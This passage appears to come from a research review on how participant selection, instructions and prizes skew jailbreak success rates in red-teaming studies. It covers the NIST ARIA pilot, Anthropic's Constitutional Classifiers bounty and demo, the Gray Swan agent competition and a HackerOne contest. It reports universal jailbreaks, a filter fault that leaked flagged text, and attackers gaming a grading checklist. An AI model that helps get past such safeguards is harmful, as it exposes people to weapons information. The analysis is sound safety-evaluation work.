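Newer studies comparing novices with experienced jailbreakers on a current model are hard to find. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, 52 of 82 attempts succeeded, but the participants' prior jailbreaking experience is unknown.

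In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult questions relevant to biological weapons. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests AI models, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Some participants could use language models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. The researchers write in the abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting such information despite the models' safeguards.

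The 89.6% figure is an inference from a few paragraphs that participants wrote after each task about how it had gone. The suggested questions asked where they had got stuck and when the model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but none mentioned safeguards or refusals. A language model searched these notes for signs of difficulty with jailbreaking and found them in 10.4% of cases. The 89.6% is all the remaining cases, including those where participants never thought to mention jailbreaking.

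The coding looks unreliable. Another of its labels, for refusals by a language model, appeared for 24.7% of the people with access to the models and 22.1% of the people without. The second group had no model to refuse them, so either the label was applied to something else or participants broke the rules. The percentages for the group with access all fit a total of 77, but the whole study had only 57 people, so people who did several kinds of task were apparently counted more than once.

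Zhang and colleagues use "novice" for people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, who were not necessarily new to chatbots. Some had worked on testing language models or writing prompts, and the researchers describe the group as extending to "expert red teamers". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) similarly uses the word for people new to laboratory work. Neither study shows how people who have never tried to jailbreak a chatbot would do.

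Participants could also switch between models. When Zhang and colleagues gave one long virology task to four models with no human involved, two of the models refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who met such a refusal could have asked another model and later reported no difficulty. The study is some evidence that safeguards in mid-2025 didn't hinder people who had several models to choose from. But it doesn't show that nine out of ten novices could jailbreak any single model, or that most novices needed to.

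Ordinary users test limits without anyone asking them to. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 chatbots built by 87 college educators, 36 of which reached real users. The builders' tests missed 74% of the adversarial uses that those users later tried. These users were trying to get around rules the educators had written, which are usually much simpler than a company's safeguards. The users were also anonymous, so nobody knows how many were beginners.

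### The missing first-time users

Many studies of chatbot users exclude first-time users by design. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey about how people check chatbots' answers, recruited from technology-oriented online communities and required earlier experience with chatbots. It treated two respondents who had never used one as ineligible. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a two-week trial of a browser extension that warns people about AI risks, required participants to use chatbots for at least an hour a day. Such rules make sense when a study needs people with habits to observe, but they also exclude the people who may be least able to recognise a bad answer.

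Dropping the rules wouldn't bring in many first-time users, at least among students. In *Student Perspectives on the Benefits and Risks of AI in Education* (2025), 15 of 262 undergraduates at the University of Florida (5.7%) said they did not use chatbots at all. At that rate, a researcher would have to survey about 1,750 students to find 100 non-users, and some of those might have tried a chatbot once and given up.

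Researchers can find beginners if they look for them specifically. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) describes an experiment with 107 people who had never used ChatGPT or had used it only once or twice. The experiment tested whether training helped them write better prompts. It didn't involve jailbreaking, but the same screening question would work for a study of safeguards.

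That experiment ran from October 2023 to February 2024, when it was still fairly common to have never used ChatGPT. Today, an adult who has never used a chatbot may be avoiding them on purpose or may rarely go online. A first-time user recruited now could therefore differ from one recruited in 2023 in age, attitude and much else, even though both would answer the screening question the same way.

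## The same applications tested by red-teamers and by ordinary users: the NIST pilot

Yu and colleagues gave novices and experts the same task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot, ARIA 0.1, that varied the task as well. One group attacked a set of chatbots, and another used the same chatbots in the ordinary way. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organizations submitted seven chatbot applications to the pilot.

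The pilot's design is more interesting than its scores, which are out of date because the applications are from 2024. Testing the same applications with red-teamers and ordinary users might show how far a success rate among attackers applies to everyone else. But the pilot was too small to show this, and its two groups differed both in who they were and in what NIST asked them to do.

The pilot used three scenarios. In "TV Spoilers", a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away anything after a chosen episode. In "Meal Planner", it had to respect a person's allergies and diet, and in "Pathfinder", it had to give accurate travel advice. Each scenario was a harmless substitute for something serious. According to *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), spoilers stand in for information such as how to obtain dangerous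 biological materials. This let NIST invite the public to attack chatbots without asking anyone to look for dangerous information. But it also makes the results weak evidence about real safeguards on such information, since companies presumably protect it far more carefully than TV spoilers.

### What each group did

The plan required three levels of testing for every application. Model testing used a fixed script of three prompts about television, five about travel and eight about food. According to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a single engineer typically ran this testing. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, while in field testing, people behaved like ordinary users.

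According to the plan by Schwartz and colleagues, NIST wanted red-teaming to show how many violations people could produce, and field testing to show how often people came across helpful or harmful information in regular use.

The pilot report (NIST AI 700-2, 2025) reprints the instructions. Red-teamers had to "adversarially interact with the application" and break its guardrails. Field testers had to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal, plan a trip, or read about a series without spoilers, then exchange messages with the application until they had what they needed.

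NIST also prepared the groups differently. Its slides for red-teamers, *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, suggest strategies for each scenario and encourage people to test it several times. Its slides for ordinary users, *ARIA Field Tester Orientation*, ask them to interact as they normally would. These users also had a "free play" conversation on a topic of their choice before each scenario.

In both groups, each session paired one person with one application. Developers had to make sure the application could be reset to the same starting state, so that nothing it picked up from one person could affect the next. A red-teamer's blog post, *ARIA AI “Red Team” Challenge*, mentions a limit of ten prompts per dialogue, which the platform didn't enforce, and a practice conversation that the writer never submitted. This is only one person's account, but if many people practised first and submitted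 only later conversations, the submitted sessions would make attacks look easier than they were.

The TV scenario may also have differed in who chose the series. NIST planned to choose it for red-teamers and let field testers choose their own. The blogger describes questioning a chatbot about a series they had watched more than once. Someone who knows the ending can tell when a chatbot has revealed it, but a field tester asking about an unfamiliar series may not notice.

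Greenberg and colleagues analysed three of the seven applications, using questionnaires from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers, along with annotations of 196 sessions. According to the plan, the pilot would be much smaller than the full evaluation. Nineteen people are too few to estimate how often ordinary users encounter a problem, however well NIST chose them. If a problem affects one user in twenty, there is a 38% chance that a random sample of 19 will include nobody affected.

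### Which dialogues counted as violations

Seven trained annotators marked 508 dialogues from the pilot. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, NIST, 2024) says that annotators treat dialogues from all three levels in the same way. This is a strength, because Anthropic's crowdworkers and the participants in the study by Yu and colleagues scored their own results.

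NIST's definition of a guardrail violation is less helpful for measuring jailbreaks, because it includes withholding permitted content as well as releasing prohibited content. A TV chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would violate its guardrails in every conversation without anyone having jailbroken it. The instructions allowed red-teamers to aim for either kind of failure.

Four of the annotators made 964 judgements about risk. They recorded a guardrail violation in 185 cases and no violation in 445. They couldn't tell in another 111, and in the remaining 223 they made no decision on guardrails because of an earlier answer. Violations therefore made up 29% of the clear decisions, or 19% of all the judgements. NIST also lists 267 "calibrated" decisions, of which 49, or 18%, were violations.

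These percentages pool all the levels, scenarios and applications, so none of them describes red-teamers or ordinary users separately. If most of the dialogues came from red-teamers, the pooled rate would mainly reflect attacks.

NIST breaks the results down by level with scores instead of rates. Higher scores mean greater risk, up to a maximum of 10. These are the annotators' scores for guardrail violations:

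| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teamers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| B, TV spoilers | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| C, meal planning | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

NIST converted every answer to a number from 0 to 10 and averaged the numbers. The score therefore depends partly on how NIST converted answers such as "unable to determine", and a score of 4.24 does not mean that 42% of dialogues contained a violation. NIST warns against comparing the applications because they did different tasks. Comparing levels within one application makes more sense, since the annotators answered the same question.

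Red-teamers have higher scores than field testers for all three applications, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if the two levels were really the same. The gaps are also small for so few sessions. If the 196 sessions were divided evenly among three applications and three levels, each combination would have about 22. If each session scored either 0 or 10 and the average was about 4, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two levels would be about 2.9 points, which is more than the largest gap between red-teamers and field testers, 2.1 points. More finely graded scores would reduce the margin, but an uneven division of the sessions would increase it for some comparisons.

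The meal planner's script of eight prewritten prompts also produced a higher score than the red-teamers did. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores for this application came from small samples. They suggest the application may have handled scripted prompts badly, or the script may have been unlike real meal planning. Under either explanation, the script can't replace a sample of people.

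The overall scores for red-teaming and field testing are even harder to compare than the guardrail scores, because they combine annotations with answers to different questionnaires. Red-teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, which would give a self-reported success rate per attempt. Field testers, who had made no attacks, rated qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The TV application's overall score was worse in field testing than in red-teaming, largely because field testers found it unhelpful and unsatisfying.

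Field testers reported whether they had noticed a problem. For the TV application, their score for seeing spoilers was 0, the lowest possible, while the annotators gave field testing a guardrail score of 3.26. Some users may not have recognised spoilers for a series they hadn't seen. The annotators also counted information that the application had wrongly withheld, which the users' question didn't cover. Both scores could therefore be right, but neither measures how often an ordinary user read a spoiler.

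The pilot doesn't show that ordinary users encounter violations half as often as red-teamers, or at any other fraction of the rate, because its scores can't be converted back into rates and they mix leaks with excessive caution. It also doesn't show that the two groups had similar results, because it was too small to rule out a large difference.

### From 457 volunteers to the top 30

The nonprofit Humane Intelligence and NIST organised the red-teaming, which the public could join through an open call. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that anyone in the United States interested in red-teaming could sign up until 9 September, and that those who passed the online round would be invited to an in-person event.

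*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants had to be at least 18 and live in the United States. The organisers particularly invited people in fields such as AI research, cybersecurity, law, ethics and policy, and they describe the resulting team as diverse and multidisciplinary. Diversity helps a team find different kinds of failure, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical. A lawyer who gives up free time to attack a chatbot is probably much more interested in AI than most lawyers are.

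The analysis by Greenberg and colleagues includes 51 of the 457 people who enrolled as red-teamers. It covers only three applications, so the others did not necessarily drop out. But if people who had little success were less likely to finish the questionnaire, the 51 would be better attackers, on average, than the full 457.

Organisers then chose the 30 highest scorers, the top 6.6% of everyone who had enrolled, for the in-person event at a security conference in October 2024. The 30 participants split into two teams and attacked office software submitted by four developers, looking for six categories of risk.

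Choosing people by past success selects for both skill and luck. The skill carries over to the next exercise but the luck doesn't, so the group should do better than the original volunteers would, and worse than it did the first time. If scores are roughly linear in skill, and the second exercise is identical to the first, the expected result is

second score = average + k × (first score − average)

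Here "first score" is the selected group's score in the first exercise, "average" is the mean score for everyone, and *k* is the share of the variation in first scores that reflects lasting differences between people. The group repeats its first result if *k* is 1 and falls back to the average if *k* is 0, which would mean its success was all luck.

Suppose the 457 people succeeded in 20% of their attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people, and their success rates followed a bell curve. The top 30 would then have averaged about 39%. If k is one half, the same 30 people would average about 30% in a repeat of the exercise.

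Anyone who took the 30% as the success rate for interested members of the public would overestimate that rate by ten points. Comparing it with the earlier 39% could also mislead. If a developer had changed its safeguards between the two events, the fall from 39% to 30% would look like an improvement, even though it would have happened without the change. A comparison group of volunteers chosen at random from the 457 would have shown that the safeguards were not responsible for the fall.

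The selection may also have favoured people with more free time. The online exercise asked for as many violations as possible, so its scoring may have rewarded extra attempts, like the summed scores in the study by Yu and colleagues. That advantage would mostly disappear at a three-day conference.

Kennedy and colleagues don't report success rates for either event, so nobody can measure these effects from their account. Even if they had, the rates would have been hard to compare because the two events had different targets and tasks. Choosing the top scorers was sensible for finding flaws in office software.

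### How much instructions can change a success rate

Suppose a larger pilot had found many more violations among red-teamers than among field testers. The red-teamers volunteered to attack the applications, so they may have been more skilled or more determined than the field testers, and they also had instructions to attack. Either difference could explain the whole gap, so the two are confounded.

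Feffer and colleagues ran simulations that kept the attacker fixed, which give an idea of how much instructions alone can matter. They started from five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic and Meta had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model then produced 100 attacks from each version against each of five target models, and 20,812 results remained after technical failures. Another model graded the replies on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as success.

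| Instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Name a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Add one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Include examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Define harm | 15.1% |
| Don't define harm | 18.7% |

The largest difference was between instructions with examples and those without, with a success rate about 1.5 times as high when examples were included. But Feffer and colleagues didn't add or remove the examples. Each original set of instructions either had them or didn't, and the averages imply that two sets did and three didn't. Anything else those two sets had in common could have caused the difference, and the same problem affects the result for definitions. The researchers also measured length after the rewriting instead of assigning it. Once they adjusted for other factors,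 short instructions did better than long ones, which reverses the order in the table.

The level of detail in the instructions is better evidence, because it was varied deliberately. On average it changed the success rate by only about two percentage points, but the direction of the change depended on the type of harm. For physical harm, the rate fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific, probably partly because naming a severe physical harm made the best-protected model refuse more often. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%.

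Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much the odds of success typically shifted when only one thing changed. Changing the kind of harm raised or lowered the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model did so by a factor of about 1.31. The kind of harm named in the instructions therefore mattered almost as much as the chatbot under attack. Someone comparing two red-teaming reports could easily mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in safety.

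The attackers in this study were all language models, which are very sensitive to wording. A person might skim the instructions and then do whatever they had planned. The patterns held with a more capable attacking model, but the researchers say simulations can't replace studies of people. On the other hand, every version of their instructions asked for an attack. The difference between "break the guardrails" and "plan a meal" is much larger than any difference they tested, so instructions could easily have had a bigger effect in the NIST pilot.

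### Giving both groups both instructions

A crossed design would separate the effect of the people from the effect of their instructions. Researchers would recruit red-teamers and ordinary users, then choose at random which half of each group attacks the application and which half uses it normally. Suppose that these were the shares of people whose sessions included a violation:

| | Told to use it normally | Told to attack it |
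|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 5% | 20% |
| Red-teamers | 8% | 40% |

A study like the NIST pilot would measure only the 5% and the 40%, so it could not explain the gap of 35 percentage points. Ordinary users told to attack would also reach 40% if the people made no difference, and would stay at 5% if the instructions made no difference. The pilot's design would give the same two numbers in both cases.

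With all four numbers, we can split the gap into two steps:

40 − 5 = (20 − 5) + (40 − 20)

Telling ordinary users to attack adds 15 points, and replacing them with red-teamers adds another 20. If we replace the people first, that adds only 3 points, because red-teamers using a meal planner normally are much like anyone else, and telling them to attack then adds 32. The effect of changing the people is therefore 3 points in ordinary use and 20 in attacks, so a single figure for it would be misleading. In this example, someone worried only about ordinary use could almost ignore who took part.

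Each person should receive only one of the two instructions. People who have just attacked a chatbot may keep testing its limits when they are supposed to be planning a holiday, and people who have just used it normally will know it better when they attack. Everything else should be the same for all four groups, including the time limit, the applications and the choice of TV series. Researchers should also decide who receives coaching, because if only the attackers do, the measured effect of the instructions will include the effect of the coaching.

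Some people will ignore their instructions, but researchers should still count them in their assigned group. If a third of the ordinary users told to attack got bored and planned a meal instead, leaving them out would keep only the people who enjoyed attacking. That would bring back the self-selection that random assignment was meant to remove.

This design would need far more field testers than the 19 in the published analysis. A study would need about 80 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level, so four groups would need about 320. The 457 volunteers would have been more than enough for the red-teaming half if the organisers had been willing to ask some of them to plan meals. However, people who signed up to break a chatbot might well have quit if given that task.

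Detecting a difference between 5% and 8% would be much harder, requiring over 1,000 people in each group. Even a study that large would not show how many users attack a chatbot without being asked. To measure that, researchers have to observe people who have received no instructions.

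## Paid experts and open competitions

In January 2025, Anthropic published the results of a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It had offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past filters around its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, and nobody won the full amount. A few days later the company let the general public attack a filtered version of the same model for a week, and a team of two got through.

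About 800 people applied for the bounty, and Anthropic invited 405. Most came through a page on the company's website. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, a language model scored their applications from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the highest scorers, taking their available time into account. Applicants also chose one of three experience levels, from newcomer to full-time bug-bounty hunter. Only about 183 people became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The reported experience levels describe all 405 invitees, so they don't show how many full-time hunters took part.

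It makes sense to screen strangers for ethics before asking them to look for weapons information, but screening also excludes some of the people the chatbot's filters are meant to stop. Nobody knows whether those people would have done better or worse than those who passed.

Anthropic estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It divided its usage logs into blocks of time and counted every block in which a person sent a query. It then chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The researchers admit that these participants may have exaggerated, which would make the estimate too high. If the estimate is right, active participants averaged about 26 hours each, far more than in any of the studies of beginners.

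### What counted as a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a single approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject and produces detailed, specific answers. The researchers care most about this kind because making a weapon involves many steps and someone without training can't tell which answers are wrong, so one lucky answer wouldn't help that person much.

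Participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, the researchers made a checklist of details from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer earned money if its checklist score was at least half that model's typical score. A universal jailbreak had to reach this level on all ten questions. The researchers also applied a stricter standard, which required an answer to be as detailed as the unguarded model's.

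Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 remained after the researchers removed those that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by a resubmission. The result depends heavily on the criterion:

| Criterion | Reports that met it |
|---|---|
| All ten questions, at half the detail | 0 |
| At least seven questions, at half the detail | 9 |
| At least six questions, at full detail | 0 |
| The easiest question alone, at half the detail | more than 30 |
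| The hardest question alone, at half the detail | 4 |

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. The researchers defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions, but their test required success on all of them. If seven out of ten questions were enough, the same data would include nine successes.

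The count of nine may be too high. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were much less useful than their scores suggested. Participants had learned to satisfy the checklist, which was easier than getting past the filters.

One report did appear to contain answers to all ten questions, but the researchers traced this to a fault that let through a short piece of text after the filter had flagged it. They didn't count the report because they were testing the filters. A test of the whole product would have had to count it, since an attacker can benefit from a failure in any part.

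### What no successes among 183 people can rule out

If each of n people has a chance p of succeeding, and they work independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a complete failure is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

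p ≈ 3 ÷ n

None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of finding one is 3 ÷ 183, or about 1.6% per person. Because people differ in skill, this bound applies to their average chance.

Using all 405 invitations would lower the bound to 0.7%, but only by counting people who barely tried as people who failed.

A 1.6% chance per person would be alarming for a popular chatbot, because 10,000 similar people making a similar effort could produce about 160 universal jailbreaks. Even a 0.1% chance would matter. At that rate, a group of 183 would have an 83% chance of finding none, while a group of 3,000 would have only a 5% chance of finding none.

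The bound is also much weaker for the best attackers, who matter most here. If, hypothetically, 30 of the 183 participants were full-time bug hunters, their failure would leave an upper bound of nearly 10% for people like them, because the other 153 participants' results add almost nothing to what we know about professionals.

The calculation doesn't apply to people unlike the participants, or to the same people with more time, a bigger prize or a team. It also holds only if the participants failed independently. If many of them tried the same ideas, the 183 failures are weaker evidence than 183 independent ones would be. The same is true of hundreds of attacks by one crowdworker.

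The researchers had made the prototype's filters so strict that they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. No company could sell a chatbot that strict, and the bound doesn't apply to a product with looser filters.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a demonstration version of the system. Its eight questions concerned only chemical weapons, and participants got an immediate result on each from an automatic grader. According to Anthropic's post about the demonstration, nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that the team had a universal jailbreak, another participant had a borderline case, and the other two had used methods that didn't qualify.

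| | Bug bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Rule for counting them | At least 15 queries and 3 blocks | Passed at least one question |
| Duration | About two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Hours per person counted | 26 | 11 |
| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

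The 339 people are a strange denominator because Anthropic selected them by their success. It wanted to see how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience, so it left out everyone who passed no questions. Of the 339, 1.2% passed all eight questions, compared with 0.03% of all 13,960 people who tried the demonstration.

Neither percentage is clearly the right one. The 13,621 people left out averaged about half an hour each, so many were probably just curious. But some may have tried hard for days and failed, and a success rate for serious attackers should include them. The bounty's rule, based on queries and blocks, is better because people could meet it without succeeding.

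The same underlying rate of universal jailbreaks could easily have produced both results. Applied to hours instead of people, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one per 1,570 hours for the bounty, and the demonstration's rate of one in 3,700 hours is well below that. The different questions and grading, and possibly different filters, could also explain some of the gap.

A result can also depend heavily on when a test ends. If the demonstration had lasted only five days, no one would have passed all eight questions. Anthropic announced the cash prizes on 5 February, two days after the start, and someone first passed all eight about three days later. The money may have attracted better attackers or kept people going, but participants may just have needed that long.

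### Tests of the successor

Anthropic later retested the original design and tested three newer ones through its bounty programme, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the results up to January 2026. The researchers counted "high-risk" attacks, which drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on six or more of eight questions. They divided this count by the number of queries because some designs received far more attacks than others. The 95% intervals below are not from the paper and assume that the high-risk attacks are independent events.

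| Version | Queries | High-risk attacks | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) | 1 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) | 0 |

The rates fall in the expected order, but their intervals overlap a lot. If the original design and the final version were equally hard to beat, a split at least as favourable to the final version would happen about 15% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than the intervals show because the queries came from a limited number of people, and the paper doesn't report how many. Without that number, nobody can calculate a success rate per participant or apply the rule of three to participants.

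Anthropic also changed the programme for the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000, gave participants practice questions with their checklists, and shifted more of the reward to attacks that worked on every question. These changes should have made universal jailbreaks more likely, so it is encouraging that participants found none. But the new questions might have been harder, which would have made universal jailbreaks less likely.

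Results for the original design have varied. The first bounty found no universal jailbreaks, the public demonstration found one, and the later tests found four attacks that got answers to every question at half the detail. The design was broadly the same each time, but its strictness, the questions and the attackers changed. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, mentions only "one universal jailbreak", apparently the one from the demonstration.

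The clearest sign of sampling bias is in a footnote about the version with two filters in sequence. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some in the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A reader who saw only the bounty result would have concluded that universal jailbreaks for this system were extremely rare or didn't exist.

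Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding one. By the rule of three, the rate for people like them could still be as high as one per 580 hours. The single high-risk attack took its finder 30 hours, but that figure doesn't show how long a typical attacker would need, because it leaves out the many people who never found one.

### 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

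Open competitions attract far more people than invitation-only bounties. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a competition in which thousands of participants attacked AI agents, which are chatbots that can also take actions such as sending emails or changing files. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes across 22 models, a success rate of about 3.5% per attempt. Participants got every model to commit all 44 forbidden behaviours many times.

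The competition therefore showed that a capable attacker could succeed in every case. It doesn't provide a participant success rate, because Gray Swan describes the number of participants only as "thousands", 161 of whom won prizes.

The leaderboard ranked people by how many different successes they had achieved, so repeating one didn't help. The top five all had 924, and speed decided their order. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably produced all 44 behaviours on 21 of the models and had no successes left to achieve. A ranking with such a ceiling can't show how much better the best attackers were than the very good ones.

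Counting each success once also affects the rate per attempt, because people have little reason to continue with a task once they have succeeded. If one person succeeds on half of their attempts and another on 1%, and both stop at their first success, the first needs 2 attempts on average and the second needs 100. Together they have 2 successes in 102 attempts, so the pooled rate is about 2%, although the average of their individual rates is 25.5%. The people who struggle dominate the pooled rate because they need the most attempts, whereas the busiest people dominate it when every attempt is paid.

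Gray Swan's rates are more useful for comparing models. They ranged from 1.5% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.5% for Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. Newer models have since replaced both. The competition sensibly hid the models' names, since participants might otherwise have chosen targets by reputation. But participants could still have given up sooner on models that seemed hard, and the best attackers may have spread their attempts across models differently from everyone else.

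### When the average describes almost nobody

In September 2025, HackerOne, which ran Anthropic's bounty, held a ten-day capture-the-flag event with the training company Hack The Box. The event had 11 security puzzles in which players had to manipulate an AI system or extract information from it. Each puzzle yielded a hidden code, or "flag", as proof that it had been solved. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 72 solved all 11.

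| Puzzles solved | Players |
|---|---|
| None | 287 |
| 1 to 9 | 93 |
| 10 | 52 |
| All 11 | 72 |

This distribution has two peaks, one at zero and the other at the top. More than half of registered players solved no puzzles, and fewer than one in five solved between one and nine. The average of 3.5 puzzles, about a third of the tasks, therefore does not describe a typical player.

Bozdemir and colleagues mostly describe the 217 "active" players, those who solved at least one puzzle. These players averaged 8.2, with a median of 10. Excluding everyone who solved nothing removes the lower peak, and most of the remaining players look like experts. The researchers also report that about 98% of active players solved the easiest puzzle, but this figure has to be high because players had to solve a puzzle to count as active. Among everyone who registered, 42% solved it.

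The lower peak is hard to interpret because it combines people who tried and failed with people who signed up and never returned. Including the second group can greatly change a success rate. A future study could separate the two groups by recording who opened at least one puzzle.

The solve rate for the hardest puzzle also depends on the denominator. The same 74 solutions give a rate of 15% among everyone registered, 34% among active players, and 44% among active players who opened the puzzle.

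When results have two peaks, the average also depends heavily on who is recruited. Among players who solved at least 10 puzzles, 59% solved the hardest one, compared with 2% of the weaker players who opened it. This gap is somewhat exaggerated, because solving the hardest puzzle helped people reach 10. At these rates, if a study recruited one strong player for every nine weaker ones and all of them tried the puzzle, about 8% would solve it. With nine strong players for every weaker one, 53% would. Reporting the two groups separately, with the size of each, would be far more informative than any average.

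### What the prizes paid for

The prizes were modest for the hours worked. Anthropic paid about $92,000 in bounties during the first test, not counting payments for the survey. That is just under $20 per estimated hour, about what it had paid freelance crowdworkers in 2022, but the income was much riskier for participants because most of the money presumably went to a few people. The demonstration paid $55,000, or about $15 per hour for the 339 people counted. Professionals could earn more elsewhere, so those who took part probably had reasons besides money, or expected to earn more than the average.

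*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, mostly for no prize. Participants said they were motivated by curiosity and fun, and to some extent by worry about harm. They included research scientists, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and are now mainly of historical interest.

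Inie and colleagues used snowball sampling: they first contacted the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. This works well for finding members of a small community that has no membership list, but it tends to reach only people who know one another. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed to take part.

The study defines red-teaming as "non-malicious", partly on the basis of these interviews. That may accurately describe people who share their jailbreaks publicly and agree to discuss them on a recorded video call. Criminals would rarely appear in such a sample, however many there were. The study can explain why hobbyists enjoy attacking chatbots, but it can't show how common malicious attackers are or what they want.

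Prizes affect what people do as well as who joins. In the first bounty, participants earned money once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's. The researchers acknowledge that better incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. The later programme paid 5% extra for each answer that reached three-quarters of the detail. A change like this could raise the measured success rate even if the same people attacked the same chatbot.

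### Experts, everyday harms and automated attackers

Experts are the right sample for studying worst-case risk because one skilled person can find and publish a jailbreak that beginners can then copy without understanding it. The average user's ability is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

A sample of experts will usually underestimate the worst case, because the best of 183 people is unlikely to be the best anywhere. The first bounty's most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. The researchers used this 60% in an illustrative model of how much the filters would hinder someone making a weapon. In a simplified version, an attacker needs detailed answers for 20 independent steps. The chance of getting all 20 is about 1 in 27,000 if each step has a 60% chance, and about 1 in 87 if each has an 80% chance. A moderately better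 attacker is therefore about 300 times as likely to succeed, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the study found the best one.

The usual objection to relying on experts is that they miss everyday harms, partly because of the instructions they are given. Anthropic gave its participants ten questions about weapons and offered no prize for finding other harms, such as poor advice to a lonely teenager. Experts also tend to know when a chatbot is wrong, so they are poor substitutes for users who would believe it. The bounty didn't penalize refusals, so a chatbot that refused every request would have had a perfect score. The prototype's filters lost nothing for refusing 44% of ordinary traffic, even though this would have been a serious problem for the public.

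The objection is right about everyday harm, but it isn't a reason to use fewer experts for worst-case tests.

In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues) reported that an attacking model trained at OpenAI had found more working attacks than human red-teamers on scenarios from the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. The comparison is OpenAI's own and covers one set of scenarios, about instructions hidden in material that agents read, so it doesn't show that machines are better at every kind of jailbreak. But it does show that a low success rate, even among excellent human attackers, isn't an upper bound on what attackers can do. A developer that wants to know the worst case now also has to test with strong automated attackers and with experts who are free to use them.

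## What changes when people keep trying or keep using

An expert's fiftieth hour of attacking a chatbot is probably more productive than the first, and someone who has used one for a year probably gets better answers than a newcomer. But a success rate can also rise over time without anyone learning from their own experience. Weaker participants may leave, which raises the average. One person may find a technique and share it with the others, or the company may update the model or its safeguards. Researchers can't separate learning from these other causes using a pooled success rate alone. The same problem affects studies of whether people come to more harm the longer they use a chatbot.

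### A rate that rises when nobody improves

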